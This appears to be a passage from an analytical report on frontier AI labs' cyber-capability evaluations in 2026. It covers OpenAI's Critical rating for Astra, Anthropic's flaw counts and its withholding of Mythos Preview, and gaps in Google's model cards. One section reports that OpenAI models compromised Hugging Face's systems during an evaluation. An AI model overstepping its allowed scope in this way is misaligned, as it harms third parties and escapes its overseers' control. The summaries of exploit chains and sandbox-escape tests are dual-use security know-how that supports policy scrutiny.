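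GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July. OpenAI rated it High because it could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out whole attacks on well-protected targets by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model had found several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. By mid-2026, OpenAI had two models that could find serious zero-days, and it rated both High rather than Critical.

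### Did the Hugging Face incident change a verdict?

During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release, and promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI tightened its security but did not raise GPT-5.6 Sol's level. On 7 August it still described the model as High, and it gave the same level to an updated version released that month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, calls Astra the first model to reach Critical, so OpenAI had not rated the prototype Critical either. Astra was not involved in the incident, and OpenAI classified it using separate tests.

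### Why OpenAI classified Astra as Critical

In an August notice, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra met the Critical threshold, citing preliminary tests and expert assessments. Less than a month later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains mostly new tests. OpenAI had retired its CTF challenges and CVE-Bench because they had become too easy for its models, and it replaced VulnLMP with other benchmarks and expert-led trials. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the tests. Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI ran the other two.

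| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used inside OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with several stages | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what programs do without their source code | 68.7 per cent | 99.2 per cent |

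Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI distrusted this result because Astra's training data probably described some of the flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during this test it found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit.

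#### The zero-day trials

OpenAI clearly considered real zero-days in reaching its verdict. The most important evidence came from two trials in which its experts asked Astra to break into widely used, well-protected software. The experts supplied the goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the search. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

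The first target was a browser. In 29 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page file. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

The other target was an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the computer. Within 12 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and written an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

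These trials went much further than Big Sleep's 2024 search of SQLite, which ended with a crash. Astra built the exploits itself and, in the browser trial, got its attack working on the public release.

#### Does the evidence fit the definition?

The evidence fits most of the Critical definition. The exploits worked, the flaws were zero-days, and the experts' rules kept human help to a minimum. The requirement that a model succeed against "many" hardened critical systems is harder to check. OpenAI described two complete successes against hardened targets in its own trials but did not specify how many the definition requires.

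Irregular's findings seem to make it even less clear whether this requirement is met. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and a modern phone. The database exploit let an attacker run commands on the server. But the browser exploit worked with an important protection switched off, and the phone flaw only let an app change or delete text messages that it had permission to read. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

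OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's setup may have helped the model perform better. For instance, Irregular kept Astra off the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave it web access. OpenAI did not explain the difference in the system card.

A strict reader could therefore argue that Astra had not quite met the definition. If OpenAI erred, it erred towards caution and to its own disadvantage, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Caution may not have been its only motive, because the label is also publicity for a very capable model. OpenAI has sensibly withheld the names of the browser and the operating system while their maintainers fix the flaws, so outsiders cannot judge how well protected the two targets were.

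## What do Anthropic's counts of flaws measure, and what did its system cards conclude?

Anthropic's counts measure how much searching and checking people did and how good its models were at finding flaws. The company publicised more than 500 flaws in February 2026 and more than 10,000 in May. People had confirmed every flaw in the February total, but the May total seems to include thousands that only the model had assessed.

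Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply, so it described its models' hacking abilities in ordinary prose in the matching system cards. In May 2025 it saw nothing catastrophic in those abilities. By February 2026 its tests had become too easy for its models, and in April it withheld a model from general release, largely because of its hacking ability.

| Showcase | Number | What it counts | Human checks | Exploits |
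|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | More than 500 | High-severity flaws in open-source software | People checked every flaw | None reported |
| Firefox, March 2026 | 22 | Flaws in one browser, 14 of them high-severity | Mozilla assessed the reports | Two crude ones, with browser protections removed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "Thousands" | Flaws the model rated high or critical | Contractors had reviewed 198 reports | Many, mostly undisclosed |
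| Project Glasswing, May 2026 | More than 10,000 | High or critical flaws found by Anthropic and about 50 partners | Outside firms had assessed 1,752 of Anthropic's own finds | Not part of the count |

### Claude 4 in 2025

Anthropic's earlier cyber conclusions relied on capture-the-flag challenges. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Opus 4 solved 12 of 15 web challenges, 8 of 22 cryptography challenges and 2 of 4 challenges on simulated networks. It also solved 22 of 39 challenges from Cybench, a public set drawn from hacking competitions.

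Anthropic concluded that the two models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It gave most weight to the network challenges, which resemble real attacks, and noted that a Claude model had for the first time solved one without assistance.

Pattern Labs, the outside company that also tested GPT-5, examined the models too. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that Opus 4 was markedly better than earlier models at identifying vulnerabilities and at changing its approach after a failure, but still struggled to keep to a long plan when it ran into an unexpected obstacle.

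Anthropic had no formal threshold, but it described two informal levels of danger. At the higher level, a model would let a poorly resourced state operate like the most capable hacking groups. Anthropic thought a model was most likely to reach that level through expert skill in advanced stages of an attack, such as finding new flaws and developing exploits. But the challenges Anthropic scored used deliberately vulnerable systems, so they could not show whether Opus 4 would find an unknown flaw in software that people use.

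### More than 500 flaws

Nine months later Anthropic had evidence of exactly that. On the day it released Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced that the model had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. They arrived at the total in four steps:

1. Search. The model worked inside a simulated computer that held the latest version of a project, along with ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers. The researchers gave it no instructions for using the tools and no scaffold built for finding flaws.
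2. Automatic checks. The researchers concentrated on memory corruption, because a crash or a memory-checking tool can confirm it.
3. Sorting. Claude criticised its own findings, removed duplicates and ranked what was left.
4. Human checks. Anthropic's researchers validated each flaw in the first batch and wrote the fixes by hand. As the numbers grew, outside researchers joined them.

This process makes it unlikely that many of the 500 were imaginary. It also means the total leaves out most other kinds of flaw, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person without crashing.

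One of the three finds that the researchers described in detail closely resembles Big Sleep's 2024 search of SQLite. Opus 4.6 first tried fuzzing Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, and reading its code, but found no flaws. It then searched the project's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places where the same mistake remained. In another case, it found a flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, that depended on how GIF compression works. The library relied on compressed data being smaller than the original, which it almost always is. Fuzzers have difficulty finding such a flaw because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations.

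Carlini and colleagues reported inputs that made programs crash, rather than working attacks. They also didn't report the cost or the number of failed searches, so the total doesn't show how much effort it took to find each flaw.

#### Did the system card use them?

In one sentence of the cyber section of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that the model is more useful for discovering vulnerabilities at scale and refers readers to the blog post on the 500 flaws. The section doesn't give the number, and Anthropic didn't explain what 500 serious flaws implied for either of the dangers it was watching for.

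One of those dangers, carried over from the Claude 4 card with little change, was that a model might discover "highly novel vulnerabilities" and so help weaker states mount catastrophic attacks. The 500 flaws were directly relevant to this danger, but Anthropic provided only a link. It could have more usefully said that the flaws were too ordinary to count, or that finding them without exploiting them was not enough.

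Anthropic said Opus 4.6 had "saturated" all its current cyber tests, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to track further progress. The model solved all the Cybench challenges it attempted when allowed 30 tries, and succeeded on 93 per cent of single tries. On CyberGym, where a model gets a rough description of a known flaw in a real project and must reproduce it, it scored 67 per cent, up from 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

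That word slightly overstates the results, since a third of the CyberGym tasks remained unsolved and Opus 4.6 failed 2 of 18 cryptography challenges. But Anthropic also reported that its staff had seen abilities the tests didn't capture, including some it hadn't expected until later.

Anthropic also reports in the card that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the model for a week, partly by having it assist human experts. The testing uncovered several new vulnerabilities in both open and closed software. Anthropic didn't give a number for these either, and it didn't separate the model's contribution from the experts'.

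Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had meaningfully better cyber skills, useful to both attackers and defenders, though the model failed many of the hardest tasks. The company made the model generally available, added monitoring for misuse, and said it might begin blocking malicious requests.

### Twenty-two flaws in Firefox

The Firefox results came a month after that card and are easier to interpret because Mozilla, which makes the browser, judged the reports. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, nearly a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

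Anthropic first tested Opus 4.6 by asking it to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It did so surprisingly often, but the researchers worried that the flaws might have been in its training data, so they gave it the current version, where any flaw it found would be new. Twenty minutes later it reported one in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw, and by the time they had filed the report, the model had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

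Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without first checking each crash. After scanning nearly 6,000 files, Anthropic had sent 112 reports. Anthropic researchers later described all 112 as "true positives", but Mozilla counted 22 vulnerabilities. Both can be right, because a program may really crash without giving an attacker anything useful. The number of reports was about five times the number of vulnerabilities and eight times the number of serious ones.

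#### Turning the flaws into exploits

Ben Asher and colleagues also asked Opus 4.6 to attack the browser using the flaws it had found. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target computer. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

Both exploits worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections, most importantly the sandbox that isolates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer. The researchers concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than exploiting them and that this gave defenders an advantage, but they doubted it would last very long.

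### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

Their scaffold was still simple. They put a project and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they first had the model rank the project's files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, then started a separate copy of the model on each promising file. A final copy read the reports and filtered out trivial ones. Human contractors checked the most serious flaws before Anthropic reported them.

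Finding a flaw still did not guarantee an exploit:

| Target | What the model found | What it could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, an operating system | A 17-year-old flaw in file sharing | Take full control of a server over the internet |
| Linux, from an ordinary user's account | Several flaws that it could combine | Take full control, in nearly a dozen cases |
| Linux, from another machine | Several memory flaws | No working exploit after several thousand scans |
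| OpenBSD, an operating system known for security | A 27-year-old flaw in networking | Crash a machine remotely |
| FFmpeg, a video library | A 16-year-old flaw | Crash the program, with an exploit unlikely |
| A virtual machine monitor, which keeps cloud customers apart | A memory flaw | No working exploit |

The FreeBSD result was the clearest, because the flaw was already public and nobody helped the model after the opening request. It was also a fairly easy target, since the usual protections did not cover that code. Anthropic reported more difficult exploits, including one that combined four browser flaws and escaped the sandbox, but it withheld the details because the flaws remained unpatched. In some of the browser work, the model found the flaws and built the first stage of the attack alone, and researchers then worked with it to make the attack more severe.

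#### What 181 exploits means

The announcement included results from a repeat of the Firefox experiment, in which Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that the researchers sorted the crashes Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five attempts starting from each, or 250 in all. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 72 per cent of these attempts. *Overview*, a set of outside notes on the card, gives its rate as 84 per cent when partial control is counted, compared with 15 per cent for Opus 4.6.

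Almost all of the 181 successful attempts used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. When the researchers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Like the March experiment, the test left out the browser's sandbox.

The figure of 181 measures how reliably Mythos Preview could recognise a good flaw among many mediocre ones and turn it into an exploit. It could do so nearly every time, which may matter more to an attacker than a longer list of flaws.

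#### What the card concluded

Anthropic gave real flaws a much larger role in the Mythos Preview system card than in the one for Opus 4.6, because it had decided to judge models mainly on real security work now that the older tests were nearly useless. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, and raised the CyberGym score to 83 per cent. Anthropic called the model "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation" and cited the zero-days it had found as evidence.

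Outside testers reported more mixed results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private simulated attacks from start to finish. They estimated that this attack, on a company network, would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. However, it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox. The testers considered these results a minimum estimate of its abilities, because it was still improving when it reached their limit on how much text it could process.

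A quick reader of the card could wrongly conclude that Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack to be low. Near the beginning, Anthropic states that "catastrophic risks remain low", but the four risks it lists don't include cyberattacks: they are two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that pursue their own goals, and automated research. In the cyber section, some 30 pages later, Anthropic describes the step-change and the resulting limits on access, but never says whether the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack would have been low had it released the model to everyone.

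### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. It attributes its decision to withhold the model largely to the model's cyber abilities. The same skills that help defenders could speed up attacks if everyone could use the model, so the company gave defenders access first.

It did this through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the organisations with access. Partners had to agree to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use for three categories of activity:

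- work with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm
- work that is sometimes legitimate but could do serious harm, such as developing exploits
- common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws

Anthropic did not block any of these for the partners, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers. For future models on general release, it planned to block the first category and most of the second.

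Anthropic's 2025 policy had promised to consider this kind of phased access for models with strong cyber skills. The company removed that passage in February 2026 but then used phased access anyway. This shows that a developer can act on dangerous cyber abilities without a threshold, and perhaps faster, since nobody had to argue about whether the model met a definition. But it leaves outsiders with no standard to hold Anthropic to next time. The company never said what evidence would have been enough to release Mythos Preview, or how much weaker a model would have to be to avoid the same restrictions.

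The decision meant that Anthropic gave up the chance to sell its best model widely, which is a substantial cost to accept just for publicity. The publicity was good, though, and a sceptic may suspect that it was part of the appeal.

### How 10,000 flaws become a few hundred fixes

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. No new system card accompanied the update because it concerned the same model. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress in software security.

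Much of the 10,000 seems to have come from Anthropic's scan of open-source software. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*, the scan produced 6,202 high or critical findings in more than 1,000 projects. One of them, a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, could have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

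The model itself rated the 6,202 flaws as high or critical. According to a passage from Anthropic that longform.social reproduces, six outside security firms had assessed 1,752 of them and found 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real. The firms confirmed only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical, so more than a third of the checked findings did not belong in a count of serious flaws.

In the May review, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in at most 62 per cent of reports, a lower rate than Anthropic had led readers to expect. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that contractors agreed exactly in 89 per cent of 198 reports. They suggested that, if this rate held, they had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. The samples and reviewers differed, so the model had not necessarily become less accurate, but the larger May sample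 is the better guide.

Anthropic applied the 62.4 per cent rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even that projection may be too high, because the company had said in April that it sent the most severe bugs for human review first. If it still did so, the unchecked findings were probably less serious than the checked ones.

#### From candidate to CVE

A finding can drop out of the count at any of several stages. Anthropic publishes the totals on a dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

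| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 37,966 | 100 per cent |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17 per cent |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16 per cent |
| Reported to maintainers, in total | 5,087 | 13 per cent |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10 per cent |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7 per cent |

Most of the 37,966 findings are missing from the last line because nobody had reviewed, reported or fixed them yet, so 1.7 per cent is not a success rate. Reviewers rejected only 367 of the findings they examined, or about 6 per cent. A large majority of the 37,966 may be real, but each is only a possible flaw until someone checks it.

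Flaws do not always go through the stages in order, either. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly from Anthropic to maintainers, and according to the dashboard these may include false positives. In April Anthropic had promised that people would check every report before it went out, but had also said it might have to relax this rule. More than 4,000 confirmed flaws are not among those reported after outside review. Anthropic had said that it did not want to overwhelm maintainers, which may be the reason.

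"Acknowledged" is also weaker than "accepted", because a maintainer may reply to a report and later decide that the bug is harmless or that someone else has already reported it.

A CVE is also a poor final measure. In May, according to a dashboard notice that Openwall (2026) quotes, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. Of those 97, 88 had a CVE or a GitHub Security Advisory, which is a similar public notice on the code-hosting site GitHub. Maintainers had released fixes for the other nine without announcing them. By November the dashboard listed 733 CVEs and advisories for 629 patched flaws, probably because one flaw can have both.

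### What VulnCheck could trace

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, searched the CVE catalogue to check Anthropic's claims against public records, and at first found very little. daily.dev, summarising an article from the trade publication CSO, reports that 75 entries mentioned Anthropic, 40 credited its researchers, and one, for the FreeBSD flaw, named Project Glasswing.

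This result reflects how CVE entries are labelled more than how the model performed. An entry need not name the programme that led to a discovery, and daily.dev notes in another summary that the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws had no CVE, although both were real. But the search did show that outsiders had to take much of the April announcement on trust.

Anthropic had anticipated the complaint. Carlini and colleagues explained that maintainers had yet to patch over 99 per cent of the flaws, and that describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial substitute, they published hashes, short codes calculated from a document. Once a report is published, anyone can check that it matches its hash, so Anthropic can't write the report later and claim to have had it all along. The researchers admitted that a hash doesn't show that the report is correct, or even that the document contains anything.

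Anthropic later set up a public ledger of its reports, which hides a project's name until the project has fixed the flaw. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and found entries that Anthropic had not updated in the first three weeks. Some flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Another company, AISLE, had found one flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. A "fixed" entry therefore doesn't always mean that Anthropic's report led to the fix, though the model may still have found the flaw independently.

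In another review, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421, so more than half of the fixes were missing from the ledger. Anthropic's separate ledgers of CVEs and GitHub advisories did not match it either. Slow updates to the ledger are the most likely cause, given VulnCheck's earlier findings.

Disclosure rules and slow patching explain most of what outsiders couldn't see in April, but less of what they still couldn't see by November. For the flaws in its April announcement, Anthropic promised to publish details no later than 135 days after reporting them. If the same limit applied to the 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May, all of them would have reached it by early October. VulnCheck points out that Anthropic keeps the right to change its deadlines, and waiting is reasonable when a volunteer maintainer needs more time. But the ledger should at least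 have included the fixes already counted on the dashboard.

### What the counts show about capability

The confirmed flaws show that Anthropic's models can find serious mistakes in software that people have tested for decades. Mozilla's 14 high-severity ratings are the best evidence, because Mozilla had no reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser. VulnCheck's low counts don't weaken that evidence, since they measure how much of the work had become public.

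The growth in the totals is much weaker evidence that the models improved. The count rose about twentyfold between February and May, but Anthropic also changed the model, added about 50 partners, scanned more projects and started counting unconfirmed flaws. An older model with the same resources would also have found more than 500 flaws. Carlini and colleagues thought that many software projects could find hundreds of flaws with Opus 4.6 or its competitors.

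Cost would be a better measure, and Anthropic released a few figures. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. If the total was 40, each finding cost less than $500. The search that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers noted that nobody could have known in advance which search would succeed.

The fairest comparison between models keeps the amount of searching fixed. Anthropic regularly gives its models one attempt at each of about 7,000 places where data enters open-source programs. It grades the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in grades 1 and 2 and one in grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in grades 1 and 2, a handful in grades 3 and 4, and ten in grade 5.

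Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many crashes as its predecessor. It could also take over ten programs completely, while its predecessor could take over none. A count of flaws would have shown the first difference but not the second, which matters far more to an attacker.

Anthropic has since made this comparison a standard part of its safety reports. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, it lists the crash-grading test and the Firefox exploit test among its cyber evaluations. In a later card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both tests. It describes Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

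## Do the safety verdicts cover the systems that hunt for flaws?

In 2026 Google announced two models built to find and fix flaws, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Its model cards and launch announcements give no cyber verdict for either. The cards cover the general models with similar names, and for most of those Google relied largely on its assessment of an earlier model. Google did assess Gemini 4 Argon, then gave selected defenders a version without cyber guardrails, the safeguards that stop a model from helping with hacking.

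### A model tuned for one job

Google took Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap general model, and trained it further to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced the resulting model on 21 July. Google planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners, and only inside CodeMender.

SiliconANGLE describes CodeMender, the scaffold, as a collection of prompts, code files and other tools that helps a model find flaws, judge how serious they are and write fixes. It calls the model several times so that separate agents can follow different paths through a program's code, then combine their findings into one report. Google argues for using a small model because a large program contains an enormous number of such paths, and many cheap calls can cover more of them than one expensive call.

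Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* presents 3.5 Flash Cyber and CodeMender as a combination. A safety verdict on the general Gemini 3.5 Flash would not account for the effect of the extra training, and one based on a simpler scaffold would also leave out whatever CodeMender adds.

### What 83.2 per cent on CyberGym means

CyberGym, which Anthropic also used, tests the ability to reproduce known flaws from rough descriptions. It contains hundreds of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Google calls it the standard industry benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, but because the flaws are already known, it leaves out a hard part of finding new ones, which is deciding where to look in code that may contain no serious mistake.

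CodeMender scored 83.2 per cent with 3.5 Flash Cyber, calling the model up to five times for each final report. SiliconANGLE reports 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Popa and Flynn took competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports, so the scaffolds and the number of attempts may differ.

The five calls could account for much of the score. If every flaw were equally hard, the calls were independent and CodeMender always selected a correct answer when there was one, a model that succeeded on 30 per cent of single calls would reach 83.2 per cent with five. The true single-call rate is probably higher, because flaws vary in difficulty and CodeMender presumably sometimes selects a wrong answer. But 83.2 per cent is the whole system's score, and an assessor who tested the model with one call could get a much lower number.

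Training data may also have raised the score. Google trains its models using a database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities and over ten years of its own fuzzing results. These sources may include some of CyberGym's flaws, and Google did not say whether it had removed them.

#### Tests on harder targets

The Big Sleep team's separate evaluation is more relevant to a cyber verdict. The team built it around critical, hard-to-find vulnerabilities in very complex software such as Chrome and Safari, and Google ran it with the model's guardrails off. On single attempts, 3.5 Flash Cyber did significantly better than the general 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash.

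Google also tested the model on the system that checks new changes to Chrome's code. The flaws in this test had never been public, so no model could have learned them from published reports. The Cyber version again did significantly better than 3.5 Flash.

In a third test, Google gave three models the same number of calls to search Chrome's V8 engine:

| Model | Different confirmed issues found in V8 |
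|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 |

The specialised model found 10 issues that both of the others missed, but its total was only 17 per cent higher than the general model's. So the extra training explains only part of Google's success at finding flaws, at least in V8. A model that anyone could use already had much of the ability, and Google also offers CodeMender to customers with its generally available models.

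Google reported a working exploit as well. Its Cloud Vulnerability Research team used 3.5 Flash Cyber to search Google's own systems, and within two hours the model found a memory flaw in a sensitive service. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time and let an attacker run code on the service remotely. The exploit got past two standard protections, one that places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses and one that stops a program from running code in memory it can also write to.

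Building an exploit is part of the most expensive stage of a serious attack, according to the cost survey behind Google's risk assessments. An exploit that defeats normal protections is therefore much stronger evidence of uplift than the 2024 SQLite crash. But Google did not say how much its experts helped, and those experts were attacking their employer's systems, which an outsider would know less well.

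### What the model cards cover

In the Flash model cards, one model's verdict rests on another's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, reports that Google had found Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below every CCL. Google judged that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities or material increase in performance in the relevant areas, so it was unlikely to reach a CCL either. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold, Google ran additional cyber tests and concluded that 3.5 Flash was still below the cyber CCL. It did not describe the tests or publish scores.

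Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) repeats this reasoning almost word for word. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) also relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro but mentions no additional cyber tests.

In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported a full new assessment, in which the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on that result.

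| Model | Date | Basis of the cyber verdict | Additional cyber testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes, without details |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes, without details |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None mentioned |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | July 2026 | No verdict given | Capability tests, not tied to the CCL |
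| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | New assessment | Part of the assessment |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None mentioned |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | September 2026 | No verdict given | Capability tests, not tied to the CCL |

The May card came out before 3.5 Flash Cyber was public. Google had less reason to leave the Cyber models out of the July and September cards, because it launched 3.5 Flash Cyber together with 3.6 Flash, and the two 3.8 models together.

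Relying on an earlier assessment is reasonable when a new model is weaker or barely different. A full assessment is slow, and Google released three Flash models in six weeks that summer. The additional tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash also show that Google did not simply assume their cyber abilities were unchanged. Those tests may have included the Big Sleep team's evaluation, but the cards don't give enough detail to tell.

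#### The gap in the 3.8 Flash verdict

The reasoning is weakest for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's model card reports no material increase over 3.7 Flash in any area of the safety framework, including cyber. But *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* attributes significant coding and reasoning gains in the core that both 3.8 models share partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity".

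Both statements could be right. Security training might make a model better at general programming without making it much more useful to an attacker, especially if the training focused on repairs. Google says it prioritized fixing flaws over offensive skills such as exploitation in 3.8 Flash Cyber. But 3.7 Flash was already above the alert threshold, and Google had treated being above it as a reason for additional cyber tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. A successor with more security training needed such tests at least as much, and Google should have published the comparison.

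If 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber differed only in their safeguards, a verdict on one would largely apply to the other, because a CCL describes what a model could do without safeguards. Google says the Cyber version has more permissive safeguards but also a special focus on expert defensive skills, so it's unclear whether the underlying models are the same. The July model is a clearer case, since Google had trained it further for security work.

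### Did Google's rules require a separate verdict?

Google could have followed its safety framework without fully assessing the Cyber models. Version 3.1 of the framework requires a full assessment before Google first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. Google DeepMind counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so 3.5 Flash Cyber would probably count as a version of 3.5 Flash.

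A later version needs its own full assessment only if it meets two conditions. It must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google must believe the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google says 3.5 Flash Cyber was significantly better than 3.5 Flash at finding difficult flaws, which seems to meet the first condition. Google has not explained how it judged the second.

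Another reason the framework suits specialised models badly is that Google defines a frontier model partly by its general abilities and checks new versions partly by their scores on general benchmarks. A small model with exceptional hacking skills might look ordinary on both counts. The framework lets Google run shorter versions of its dangerous-capability tests on a new version, which would reveal those skills, but doesn't require it.

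Google can also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance body decides that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL. This exemption may have covered the July pilot, but it is harder to apply to 3.8 Flash Cyber, whose access programme had more than 650 partners at launch. Google has not said whether it used the exemption for either model.

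Limiting access reduces the danger from customers, but it doesn't protect against theft of the model. Outsiders can't tell from the published verdicts whether a flaw-hunting model that can write reliable exploits needs the stronger security that Google recommends at the cyber critical capability level (CCL).

### Taking the guardrails off

Google distributes its strongest cyber tools through the Fairwind Program, which it launched on 2 September 2026. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, lists governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology companies as the first participants. Participants must limit access to employees who work on security, incident response or penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), and must use protections such as multi-factor authentication.

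Gemini 4 Argon went to these defenders first. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that the defenders and Google's internal teams would get a version without cyber guardrails, while developers and consumers would wait for one with guardrails. Google has since opened Argon to paying subscribers.

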